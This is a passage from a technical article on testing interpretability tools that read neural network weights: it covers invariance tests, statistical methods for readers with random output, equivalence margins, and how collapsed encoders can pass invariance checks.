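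Training on transformed copies made the reader close to invariant on shapes but not on digits. Six labels changed on shapes, all from right to wrong. On digits, 76 of 200 labels changed, as reported in the example above, which used this same reader.

### Photographs, with the cause isolated

Shapes and digits are easy material, and networks with one hidden layer are very shallow. For a harder test, Cha and colleagues next fitted sine fields with two hidden layers to 1,600 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and tested on 400 of them. They trained each type of reader nine times, using three random starts on each of three sets of fits, and averaged the results.

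HiddenProbe, the reader from Sarangi and colleagues that uses a network's hidden activations as well as its outputs, got 30.0% of the unchanged fields right. Shifting every hidden bias by one whole period in a random direction changed 61.6% of its predictions and cut its accuracy to 21.9%. Three-period shifts cut it to 14.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

To find out which part of the input caused the failure, Cha and colleagues tested the two variants described earlier, one with phase wrapping and one with products of responses. Both have the same classifier as the original and the same number of parameters, 447,908. Whole-period shifts changed none of the phase-wrapped variant's predictions, and its accuracy on unchanged fields was 29.3%. This ties the failure to the phase information that the wrapping removes. Sign changes still altered 19.1% of this variant's predictions,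 although its accuracy fell by only 0.64 points. None of the tested shifts, sign changes or reorderings changed any of the product-based variant's predictions, and its accuracy was 28.7%.

The reader trained on one-period shifts still changed 18.0% of its predictions under those shifts, but it would easily have passed an accuracy check because its accuracy rose from 29.4% to 30.2%.

Two readers that work directly on the weights did far worse. Under one-period shifts, a graph-based reader fell from 25.2% to 12.9%, and 81.6% of its predictions changed. A reader of weight statistics fell from 23.8% to 10.8%, and 87.5% of its predictions changed. Reordering the neurons changed no prediction by any reader in the study. A test limited to reordering, the symmetry that designers of weight readers have worked on most, would have missed these failures.

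All of these accuracies are low. An ordinary image classifier given the pictures stored in the fields reached 44.1%, and a small network given the output colours at 64 grid points reached 34.9%. Both were more accurate than any reader of hidden activations or weights.

### The reader as its designers released it

A reader trained on only 1,000 photographs may rely on accidental patterns that more data would remove. Cha and colleagues therefore returned to the public collection of 60,000 fields and the training recipe that came with HiddenProbe. They trained three readers on 45,000 fields and tested them on 10,000. For comparison, they did the same with ProbeGen, an earlier reader that uses only a network's final outputs.

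| Harmless change | HiddenProbe accuracy (%) | HiddenProbe predictions changed (%) | ProbeGen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 57.3 |
| One-period shifts | 57.6 | 7.3 | 57.3 |
| Three-period shifts | 54.4 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| Sign changes | 57.9 | 10.5 | 57.3 |
| Reordering | 57.8 | 0.0 | 57.3 |

None of ProbeGen's predictions changed under any of these transformations. Some of HiddenProbe's did, but its accuracy is a poor measure of how many. One-period shifts changed about one in fourteen of its predictions and lowered its accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Sign changes altered more than one in ten, and its accuracy rose slightly.

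Three-period shifts also reverse the ranking of two readers. Sarangi and colleagues reported 58.0% for HiddenProbe on this benchmark and 57.0% for ProbeGen. After the shifts, which leave every stored picture unchanged, HiddenProbe trails by almost three points. Its lead holds for networks whose biases resemble those in the training collection.

One-period shifts changed 7.3% of predictions here, compared with 61.6% in the study with 1,000 training photographs. Cha and colleagues do not identify the reason. The larger training set may have helped. The shifts were also smaller, because a period is $2\pi/\omega$ and the released fields use a frequency of 30 instead of 8, which makes one period about 0.21 instead of 0.79. A three-period shift in the released fields, 0.63, changed 22.0% of predictions.

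### When an invariant code is hard to use

The gap between the normalised readers of shapes suggests that removing the unwanted variation is not enough on its own. Cha and colleagues tested this directly on the digit fields by evaluating each field at 169 grid points and giving a reader the activations of all 64 hidden neurons at every point. Accuracy was 15.2% with the original features, and rose to 38.5% when the neurons were rescaled and sorted into canonical form in both training and testing.

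Cha and colleagues then completed the input by adding the outgoing weights $v_j$ and the output bias $c$. The complete input determines the field's brightness at a grid point $x$ exactly, as $\sum_j v_j h_j(x) + c$, where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$. The reader given this input reached 38.7%. When they computed the sums themselves and gave the 169 results to the same type of reader, it reached 81.5%, almost the same as a reader of the field's outputs (81.3%).

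The complete input therefore contained the information in a form that does not depend on arbitrary choices, but training did not find the sum that makes it useful. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the complete input has 10,881 numbers and its reader needed 2.9 million parameters, while the reader of the 169 sums needed about 112,000, and both learned from only 600 fields. More data might narrow the gap. Even so, a trained reader can score 100% on invariance and still miss most of what its input contains.

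### Readers with random output

So far we have assumed that a reader always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that reads weights as text samples its answer, so two runs on the same input can differ. When Cha and colleagues showed four OpenAI models the printed weights of 60 shape fields and asked for the shape, two runs on the same input disagreed for 8.3% to 38.3% of the fields, depending on the model. Some disagreement after a harmless change is therefore inevitable.

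Using only one run as the reference is risky. GPT-6.1 Terra named 42 of the 60 shapes correctly on its first pass over the original weights, 36 on a second pass over the same weights, and 29 after reordering and rescaling. The drop to 29 looks convincing when compared with the first pass ($p = 0.004$) but not when compared with the second ($p = 0.19$).

An obvious remedy is to run the reader twice on the original input and subtract that disagreement from the disagreement between original and transformed inputs. This does not work either. Let $p$ and $q$ be the vectors of answer probabilities for the original and the transformed input. Two independent answers, one from each, disagree with probability $1 - p^\top q$, and two answers to the original disagree with probability $1 - \|p\|^2$. The difference is

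$$\|p\|^2 - p^\top q.$$

Suppose there are two possible answers. On the original input, the reader picks between them at random with equal probability, so $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. On the transformed input, it always gives the first answer, so $q = (1, 0)$. Both disagreement rates are 50%, so their difference is zero even though the reader's behaviour has changed substantially. With $p = (0.6, 0.4)$ and the same $q$, the difference is $-0.08$.

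What is missing is how much the answers vary on the transformed input. Repeating that input too, and subtracting the average of the two within-input disagreement rates, gives

$$(1 - p^\top q) - \tfrac12\big[(1 - \|p\|^2) + (1 - \|q\|^2)\big] = \tfrac12\|p - q\|^2.$$

This is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. In the coin-flip example it is $0.5 - \tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$.

We can estimate it by counting pairs of matching answers, called collisions. Suppose a reader's answers for one picture are "circle, circle, ring" on the original weights and "ring, ring, ring" on the transformed ones. Within the first group, 1/3 of the pairs match, and within the second, all of them do, so the average is 2/3. Of the nine pairs that take one answer from each group, 1/3 match. The estimate for this picture is $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$. A single picture's estimate can be negative, but the average over pictures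 has no systematic error.

This average is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of the distance between two distributions. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies that measure to text samples to check which language model a company is actually serving. The answers have to be compared separately for each picture, because a harmless change that swapped every "circle" and "ring" could leave the overall share of each answer the same.

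More runs on the original inputs cannot make up for collecting only one answer per transformed input. Cha and colleagues prove this with a worst case. Suppose the reader guesses uniformly on every original picture. On each transformed picture it always gives the same answer, but that answer is chosen at random for each picture. With one answer per picture, this looks the same as uniform guessing, and only a second answer to the same picture would reveal the difference.

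### A study with three repeats on each side

Cha and colleagues then ran a new study with the two models that had read the original weights best, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each of the 60 fields, each model gave three answers for the original weights and three for the transformed weights, for a total of 720 answers.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original weights (%) | 88.3 | 86.7 |
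| Accuracy, transformed weights (%) | 81.1 | 79.4 |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −7.2 (−12.8 to −2.2) | −7.2 (−12.8 to −1.7) |
| Disagreement between repeats of the original (%) | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Disagreement between original and transformed (%) | 15.7 | 20.9 |
| Collision estimate | 0.0185 | 0.0259 |

The main test, chosen in advance, was a permutation test. If the change makes no difference and the calls are independent, any three of a picture's six answers are equally likely to be the ones from the original weights. There are 20 ways to choose those three. The test computes the collision estimate for every split of each picture's answers, then finds how often picking one split per picture at random gives an average at least as large as the real one. After a correction for running two tests, $p = 0.162$ for both models, so the study couldn't reject the hypothesis that the answers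 had the same distribution before and after the change.

Accuracy can fall by seven points without a significant result because the test misses some lost correct answers. Suppose five of the six answers for a picture are "circle" and the sixth, on transformed weights, is "ring". The collision estimate is then zero for every split, so the picture adds nothing to the test. If the shape is a circle, though, the accuracy comparison counts the "ring" answer as a loss for the transformed weights. For Astra, all six answers agreed on 40 pictures and a single answer differed on 11, so only nine pictures could contribute to the test. Sol had 13 that could.

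Accuracy was a secondary measure, but the differences have the same sign for both models, and both intervals exclude zero. Most likely, Astra and Sol do somewhat worse on transformed weights, and the study was too small to confirm this with the stricter test. Cha and colleagues showed how weak that test can be by simulating experiments from the known answer probabilities of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose true discrepancy averaged 0.0135. With 60 fields, the test detected this discrepancy in 11.5% of simulated experiments when there were three repeats on each side, and in 7.0% when there were two.

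*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports similar trouble with the test from *Model Equality Testing*. On smaller language models, the test distinguished a compressed copy from the original less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is how often such a test raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

A model's answer can still change between runs when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its sampling, is set to zero, because small numerical differences arise on the company's servers. The exact test assumes independent samples, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes three such runs and warns that they are not independent.

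### When nothing changes

Suppose a tester applies a harmless change to 60 inputs and no label changes. If the true disagreement rate were $d$, the chance of seeing no changes would be $(1-d)^{60}$. This falls to 5% at $d = 4.9\%$, so the result rules out rates above 4.9% with 95% confidence and no more than that. A reader that mislabels one network in 25 after a harmless change could easily pass. (The 95% interval that Cha and colleagues use is two-sided, and gives a limit of 6.0%.)

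For larger samples the limit is roughly $3/n$:

| Inputs tested with no change | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The inputs have to be separate networks or pictures, so 16 transformed copies of each of 60 fields don't count as 960 inputs. The limit applies only to inputs and transformations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Finding no label changes under one-period shifts therefore doesn't show what happens under three-period shifts. Resampling doesn't help, because every redraw from 60 unchanged labels contains no changes, which gives an interval from zero to zero.

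An algebraic proof can establish invariance for cases that a sampled test does not cover. ProbeGen reads only outputs, so its design guarantees invariance in exact arithmetic, and the test on 10,000 fields checks the code and the effect of rounding. Raw class scores can still change when the labels do not. Under three-period shifts, the HiddenProbe variant built from products kept every label, but its scores moved by up to 0.0003.

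### Testing for equivalence

Claiming that a reader is invariant requires a test designed for that claim. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption, so a small enough study will almost always "pass". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and argues that the test should instead assume a difference and require evidence against it.

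The tester first sets a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter, and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $-m$ or lower and one against $+m$ or higher. If both reject at the 5% level, the tester may conclude that the difference lies inside the margin. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must fit entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this method to compare two kinds of probe on the activations of ten models, with a margin of 0.03 on a correlation score.

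The equivalence margin needs a justification from outside the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences of interest ranged from 30 to 48. A badly chosen margin can make passing the test worthless. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the margin was 5 points and the rival explanation predicted an effect of 5 points or more. The paper acknowledges that equivalence within the margin therefore did not exclude an effect at that threshold.

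A real difference can also fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points between the languages. Ordinary tests found a difference for four models, but no difference was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models passed the equivalence test.

For weight readers, which quantity is tested matters as much as the margin. Under one-period shifts, the released HiddenProbe's accuracy changed by −0.23 points, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.02, so it would pass an equivalence test on accuracy with a margin of one point. But 7.3% of its predictions changed, so it would fail a test that allowed at most 5% disagreement. A claim of invariance should rest on the disagreement rate. Because that rate can't be negative, the test needs only an upper limit. The tester computes the 95% upper bound on the rate, as in the table above, and checks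 that it is below the limit. With 60 inputs and a limit of 5%, a reader passes narrowly if no predictions change, but fails if even one does, because the bound rises to 7.7%.

Accuracy is the right measure for a separate question, which is how much a repair reduces performance. The phase-wrapped variant of HiddenProbe scored 0.75 points below the original on unchanged fields, with a 95% interval for the difference from −2.47 to 1.03. The loss isn't significant, but the result doesn't prove equal accuracy, since a loss of two points remains quite possible.

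Readers with random output need far more data for the same kind of claim. Cha and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee for the collision estimate, which measures a quantity between 0 and 1. With 60 pictures, the guaranteed margin of error is 0.26 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,660 pictures, each with repeated answers on both sides.

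## Why a collapsed encoder passes an invariance test

Every measure in the previous section compares codes for different versions of one input. Suppose an encoder ignores its input and always returns the same code $c$. For any input $x$ and any harmless change $g$, the distance between the two codes is

$$\|f(gx) - f(x)\| = \|c - c\| = 0,$$

which is the best possible score. A stricter pass mark doesn't help, because no encoder can score below zero. Adding harmless changes to the list doesn't help either. Each new change gives a useful encoder another chance to fail, while the constant encoder passes them all.

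### Three encoders and one pass mark

An auditor has two fine-tuned models, A and B. Model A flatters users and model B does not. The auditor makes two versions of each model by reordering its units, then tries three encoders that each turn a model into a single number.

| Encoder | A, version 1 | A, version 2 | B, version 1 | B, version 2 | Distance between versions | Mean distance between A and B | Ratio |
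|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Shrunken | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

If the pass mark is a distance of 0.05 between versions, the sound encoder fails, even though checking whether its code is above 1 is enough to tell the two models apart. The shrunken encoder passes only because its codes are the sound encoder's divided by 100, which is a change of units. The constant encoder also passes, although its code doesn't distinguish the models.

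Dividing by the mean distance between A and B removes the effect of units. The sound and shrunken encoders now both score 0.1, so they pass or fail together. (The "sens" ratio of Speicher and colleagues would give 0.14 here, because its denominator also includes pairs of versions of one input. With many different inputs the two denominators are almost equal.) Suppose the auditor sets a pass mark of 0.2 for the ratio. The constant encoder's result then depends entirely on what the auditor does with 0/0:

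- If the auditor defines it as 0, the constant encoder passes with a perfect score. Cha and colleagues use this convention for their orbit-variance share, although they always report accuracy beside it.
- Adding a tiny number to the denominator, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, also gives 0 and a pass.
- If the auditor defines it as 1, on the grounds that a harmless change moves the code exactly as far as switching models does, the encoder fails.
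- If the auditor leaves it undefined, the result depends on the script. Numerical software usually returns "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false. A script that accepts ratios below 0.2 will reject the encoder, and one that rejects ratios above 0.2 will accept it.

Rounding makes the ratio even less reliable. If the constant encoder's codes differ by chance in the eighth decimal place, both distances are tiny random numbers and their ratio will usually be near 1. An almost constant encoder then fails the test, although an exactly constant one may pass. It is safer to report the two distances separately and reject any encoder whose distance between codes for different inputs falls below a stated minimum.

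### Cosine similarity and shared offsets

Testers often compare vector codes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It ignores the length of the codes, so shrinking them has no effect, but it misleads when all the codes share a large offset. Suppose an encoder gives model A the code $(10, 0)$ and model B the code $(10, 1)$. Their similarity is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 + 0 \cdot 1}{10 \cdot \sqrt{101}} \approx 0.995.$$

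A score of 0.995 between two versions of one model doesn't show that the encoder is invariant, because A and B, which behave differently, get the same score here. That score doesn't show that the encoder has collapsed either, since the second entry of the encoder's output separates A from B perfectly.

Subtracting the dataset's average code from every code removes the offset. If the average is $(10, 0.5)$, the two codes become $(0, -0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, with a similarity of $-1$. The average has to come from a large and varied set of inputs, because centring two different codes on their own average always gives a similarity of $-1$. For a constant encoder, centring leaves only zero vectors, so the similarity is again 0/0.

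### A reader that always answered F

In the audit by Cha and colleagues, a real reader behaved like the constant encoder. They gave the printed weights of the 60 shape fields to several small public language models as well as the large OpenAI models. Each prompt listed the six shapes next to the letters A to F, in a random order that stayed the same for every version of one picture. The model's answer was the letter it scored highest.

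Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, answered F for all 60 fields, and did so again when the researchers deleted the weights from the prompt. Reordering the neurons, rescaling them, doing both, and converting the weights to canonical form changed none of its 60 answers, so it would narrowly pass a test that allows 5% disagreement. GPT-6 Astra, which named most of the shapes correctly, would fail the same test, mostly because its answers vary from run to run even without these changes.

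Qwen's accuracy was 21.7% because F happened to be the right letter for 13 of the 60 pictures. Guessing would give 16.7%, which is inside the 95% interval of 13.1% to 33.6%. The random order of the letters also hid the problem. F stood for different shapes in different prompts, so a tester who recorded only the shape names would have seen answers that varied from picture to picture but stayed the same under harmless changes.

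Two controls help identify such a reader. One deletes the weights and keeps the rest of the prompt. In an earlier run, this cut Astra's score from 52 correct answers out of 60 to 10, so Astra had been using the weights. The other control replaces the weights with the name of the shape, to check that the model understands the question and can pick the right letter. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 58 correct answers with the name and 11 with the weights. Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, gave 60 with the name, 7 with the weights and 9 with neither. Both could follow the instructions but couldn't read the weights. Cha and colleagues note that the prompt with the name is much shorter, so the comparison doesn't establish why reading failed.

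A correction meant to improve a reader can make it look more invariant without making it useful. Small models often favour one letter whatever the question, so Cha and colleagues subtracted the score that each letter received without the weights. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, this lowered the disagreement rate from 13.3% to zero, but accuracy also fell, from 15.0% to 13.3%.

When the correct labels are known, it is also useful to report the share of inputs that the reader gets right both before and after the change. The digit reader trained on transformed copies was right both times on 94 of the 200 digits, or 47%. A reader that always named the same digit would score about 10%. This baseline depends on the test set. If 90% of the networks in a test set share a label, a reader that always gives that label will have 90% accuracy, 90% correct both times, and no disagreement. Testers should therefore calculate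 every score for a constant reader on the same data and report it next to the real results.

### How training produces collapse

An encoder can learn to collapse if its training rewards only agreement between versions of an input. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, give a typical objective of this kind, called an alignment term. If $u_i^v$ is the code of version $v$ of input $i$, and $m_i$ is the mean code of that input's versions, the term is

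$$\frac{1}{nVd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|u_i^v - m_i\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $V$ the number of versions of each, and $d$ the number of entries in a code. For the three encoders in the table, it equals 0.01, 0.000001 and 0. Dividing all codes by 100 divides the term by 10,000, so training can make progress just by shrinking the codes. A constant encoder reaches the minimum. An encoder that was perfectly invariant and still separated A from B would reach it too, but the objective gives training no reason to prefer that encoder.

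Researchers met this problem in self-supervised learning, where an encoder trains on unlabelled images by matching its codes for two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops of one photograph. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA* that older training methods protect against it. Training with labels forces the encoder to keep different classes apart, and training on reconstruction forces it to produce a code from which the decoder can recover the input. SAEs and NLAs train on reconstruction, so a constant code would give them a very high reconstruction loss.

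Weight readers usually train on labels, but the risk returns when a designer adds a penalty for disagreement between transformed copies. Suppose the total loss is the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the disagreement. A reader with classification loss $T$ and disagreement $\delta$ has a higher total than a constant reader with classification loss $T_0$ whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{T_0 - T}{\delta}.$$

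With six equally common classes, the best constant prediction has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. A reader with a loss of 0.50 and a disagreement of 0.01 has a higher total loss than the constant once $\lambda$ exceeds about 129. Below that value, collapsing completely would raise the reader's total loss, but dropping a distinction that has little effect on the classification loss can still lower it by reducing the penalty.

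Self-supervised learning has produced several remedies. SimSiam (Chen and He, 2020) passes two versions of an image through the same encoder and trains a small extra network to predict one code from the other. A "stop-gradient" treats the code being predicted as a fixed target, so each step adjusts the encoder only through the predicting side. A constant still minimises the loss, but in practice training no longer ends up there. Contrastive methods instead add a term that pushes the codes of different images apart. Wang and Isola (2020) described the two aims of these methods as alignment and uniformity. They measured uniformity on codes of length 1 as

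$$\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2}$$

over random pairs of inputs, where lower is better. A constant encoder has perfect alignment, but every distance in this formula is zero, so it scores 0, the worst possible value. VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) adds a penalty when the standard deviation of any entry falls below a threshold, and another when different entries are correlated. Without the correlation penalty, the encoder could satisfy the spread requirement by copying one number into every entry.

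Balestriero and LeCun compare developing these safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They complain, among other things, that degenerate codes can still minimize some of the criteria.

### Complete, dimensional and partial collapse

Balestriero and LeCun distinguish *complete collapse*, in which all inputs get nearly identical codes, from *dimensional collapse*, in which the codes lie in a low-dimensional subspace. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found that contrastive methods avoid complete collapse but still suffer from dimensional collapse, and identified two causes. One is strong augmentation. If augmentation varies a feature more than the images themselves do, the encoder can improve agreement by suppressing that feature. The other is that gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions in multilayer networks, even without strong augmentation.

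An architecture chosen for its invariance can also contribute to collapse. *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) traces dimensional collapse in graph encoders partly to their pooling layer, which combines a graph's nodes without regard to their order. Many weight readers use similar pooling to achieve invariance to the order of neurons. The paper studied contrastive training on graphs, so its result doesn't carry over directly to weight readers trained on labels, but it is a good reason to check for collapse in the codes of any encoder that pools.

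Dimensional collapse can preserve all the information a user needs. The sound encoder in the table uses one dimension and separates the two models. If we padded its code with 99 zeros, the code would use only one of its hundred dimensions but would be just as useful.

*Partial collapse* means that the encoder loses some meaningful distinctions and keeps others. Speicher and colleagues deliberately produced it by pasting small pictures of ten objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and training an encoder to classify the photographs, a task to which the pasted objects were irrelevant. They froze the encoder and trained a new output layer for each of several tasks. These layers classified 97% of the photographs correctly but only 15% of the pasted objects, where guessing would give 10%. An encoder trained on the same photographs without pasted objects reached 56% on the objects. The sens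 ratio for the encoder trained with pasted objects was 0.08 when the object changed and 1.00 when the photograph changed.

A value of 0.08 is good for a user who wants to classify the photographs, because the pasted objects are a distraction, but it indicates partial collapse for a user who wants to identify the objects. The overall spread of the codes doesn't reveal this collapse, because differences between the photographs keep the codes far apart.

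The same encoder reached 100% on the objects when they appeared alone on a black background, so it could represent each one. But its codes contained almost no information about an object pasted onto a photograph. A tester who used only the pictures with black backgrounds would have concluded that the encoder was sensitive to the objects.

A single entry of a code can also collapse. For example, an SAE feature may be active on every text, so it stays active under any rewording.

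### Standard deviation and effective rank

Two measures detect the more severe kinds of collapse without any labels. The first is the standard deviation of each entry over a varied set of inputs. It is 1.0 for the sound encoder in the table, 0.01 for the shrunken one, and 0 for the constant one. Because the standard deviation depends on units, the tester needs a reference to compare it with, such as the size of the rounding error. If all codes have length 1, a natural reference is $1/\sqrt{d}$, the value when $d$-dimensional codes spread evenly in all directions. This measure misses dimensional collapse, because a code that copies one number into a hundred entries can have a large standard deviation in every entry.

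Effective rank fills that gap. To compute it:

1. Put the codes in a matrix with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column.
2. Find the singular values $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ of the matrix. Each is proportional to the spread of the codes along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
3. Divide by their sum to get shares $p_k = s_k / \sum_j s_j$.
4. Take the exponential of the entropy, $\exp\!\big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\big)$.

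For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562, and the effective rank is about 1.75. Two equal values give an effective rank of 2, and values of 4 and 0 give 1. If the tester skips the centring step, a large shared offset counts as the main direction and distorts the result.

Published figures are hard to compare because papers use different formulas. Some compute the shares from squared singular values, which gives 1.38 in this example. Das and Chaudhari use the participation ratio, another measure of effective dimensionality. Its usual formula, $(\sum_k s_k^2)^2 / \sum_k s_k^4$, gives 1.22. Effective rank also does not depend on the scale of the encoder's output, so the sound and shrunken encoders get the same value, and for a constant encoder it is undefined (0/0). It should therefore be reported with a measure that does depend on scale.

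The result also depends on which vectors the tester measures. Many self-supervised methods add an extra network, the projector, after the encoder during training and then discard it. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), dimensional collapse appears in the projector's output but not in the encoder's. For an interpretability tool, the tester should measure the vectors that people or later programs use.

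### How a spread test can miss collapse

LeJEPA, a recent training method from Balestriero and LeCun, is meant to rule out collapse. Its regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. SIGReg projects a batch of codes onto many random directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve. If the match were perfect in every direction, the codes would be isotropic and could not have collapsed. Balestriero and LeCun therefore say that LeJEPA eliminates collapse by construction.

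Das and Chaudhari show that this guarantee is weak for batches of ordinary size. They confined each batch of 256 codes, with 64 entries per code, to a smaller subspace, then adjusted the codes to minimize SIGReg, as training would. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted every batch that filled only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that filled only 32.

They explain this by comparing two sources of variation. When codes fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance of the projection differs across directions. This effect, measured as a variance, is $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, or 0.010 for $r = 48$ and $d = 64$. But even for perfectly isotropic codes, a variance estimated from $n$ samples varies by chance, with a variance of about $2/n$, or 0.008 for 256 codes. The two numbers are too close for the test to distinguish collapse from chance. Using more random directions changes neither number, but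 using 1,024 codes reduces the chance variation to 0.002, and the test then rejected the batches of rank 48. For a fixed ratio of $r$ to $d$, the test also gets weaker as $d$ grows.

A different statistic works better on the same small batches. Das and Chaudhari look at the angles between codes. For isotropic codes, the squared cosine between two of them averages $1/d$, or 0.0156 here, and with 256 codes that average fluctuates by only about 0.0001. If the codes fill only $r$ dimensions, the average can't fall below

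$$\frac{n/r - 1}{n - 1},$$

which is 0.0170 for $r = 48$. The difference looks small, but it is about eleven times the chance variation. The regulariser they built on these angles rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

SIGReg is also insensitive to collapse that affects only a few inputs. If a share $p$ of the codes in a batch are identical, SIGReg is multiplied by only $1 + 2p$. One repeated image in a batch of 256 raised SIGReg by 0.8% but made the angle-based measure 6.2 times as large.

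Full spread may not be the right goal. Balestriero and LeCun argue for it on the grounds that, if the codes vary more in some directions than others, a linear classifier will always do worse on some task. Das and Chaudhari reply that this concerns the worst possible task, whereas real tasks have structure. They also show that the alignment term favours shorter codes for ambiguous images, whose versions get more varied codes, while an isotropic Gaussian requires length and direction to be independent. When they replaced SIGReg with a regulariser that doesn't require this, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose by 1.8 points. The case for full spread is weaker still for an interpretability encoder, because the user usually cares about a limited set of distinctions.

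Even a perfect measurement of spread would miss two kinds of bad encoder. An encoder that returned fresh random numbers for every input would have a high standard deviation and full rank, but it would fail an invariance test because two versions of one input would get unrelated codes. An encoder that stores 49 of 50 independent attributes, each in its own direction, can be perfectly invariant with an effective rank of 49, so neither test would reveal that it is useless to an auditor who needs the fiftieth.

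### What a classifier's predictions reveal about its code

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows when testers can determine a property of an encoder from a classifier's predictions alone, without measuring the code. A classifier consists of an encoder $h$ and a head $c$ that turns the code into a prediction, so its output is $c(h(x))$. Many pairs $(h, c)$ can give the same predictions for all inputs, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all such pairs a fiber. He proves that predictions determine a property of the encoder exactly when every pair in the fiber has the same value of that property. If two pairs in the fiber differ in that property, no amount of prediction data can show which pair is in use.

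Such pairs are easy to construct. Take any encoder, append extra numbers $q(x)$ to its code, and let the head ignore them:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

The predictions are identical by algebra, but the code now contains whatever $q$ contains. Sevetlidis tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier by appending 128 numbers to its 512-entry code. In one version, the numbers came from a network trained to register changes such as flips and colour shifts, and in another they were random.

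| | Original code | With learned numbers | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten classes (%) | 93.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Predictions that differ from the original | – | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier at naming the change applied to the image (%) | 59.5 | 79.1 | 59.4 |
| Effective rank | 15.9 | 20.1 | 38.7 |

The random numbers more than doubled the effective rank without adding any information about the changes. The learned numbers did add information, but they raised the rank far less and made the code less invariant. Sevetlidis measures invariance by how far a change moves the code, divided by the length of the original code. This ratio rose by 0.15 for colour shifts, 0.14 for crops, 0.08 for flips and 0.05 for rotations, while every prediction stayed the same.

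Dividing by the code's length brings back the problem of shared offsets. When Sevetlidis appended a colour histogram instead, the distance for rotations fell by 0.04, probably because rotating a picture hardly affects its colours, so the histogram lengthened the code without moving it much further. Similarly, appending a large enough constant to any code would bring its distance close to zero for every change.

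Appending useless numbers to a code may seem artificial, so Sevetlidis also compared encoders trained in different ways to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, choosing versions with similar performance. The values below are averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Effective rank | Invariance distance | Accuracy at naming the background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
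| Ordinary | 87.7 | 35.7 | 0.387 | 88.7 |
| Narrow code | 88.3 | 1.9 | 0.278 | 82.1 |
| Information penalty | 88.8 | 1.8 | 0.444 | 85.5 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0 | 20.8 | 0.326 | 89.3 |

These encoders make similar but not identical predictions, so they illustrate the theorem less strictly than the appended numbers do. They also give reason for caution about effective rank, since codes with an effective rank below 2 classified the birds as well as codes with a rank of 36. This makes sense because a choice between two classes needs only one direction. A linear classifier could still identify the background, land or water, from the low-rank codes more than 80% of the time. Rank was of little use here for predicting performance on bird classification, the only task that mattered in this comparison, although *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* reports that it is a good proxy for later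 performance in self-supervised image encoders. That may hold when the later task is unknown and could depend on many features.

The theorem also shows that if the head never gives the same output for two different codes, the predictions stay the same under a change exactly when the code does, so testing the predictions is enough to test the code's invariance. Most classifiers don't meet this condition, since their heads turn a code of hundreds of numbers into a few class scores.

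If a classifier gives different predictions for two inputs, their codes must differ, because the head can't produce two outputs from one code. So if a classifier reliably tells flattering models from others, its encoder must preserve that distinction. Identical predictions don't show that the codes are the same, because the head can map different codes to the same prediction.

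## Testing sensitivity to meaningful changes

The constant encoder fails a sensitivity test, because the test requires the code to change when something the user cares about changes. Which changes count depends on the user's purpose, so that purpose has to be specified before the test is designed.

### Building the pairs

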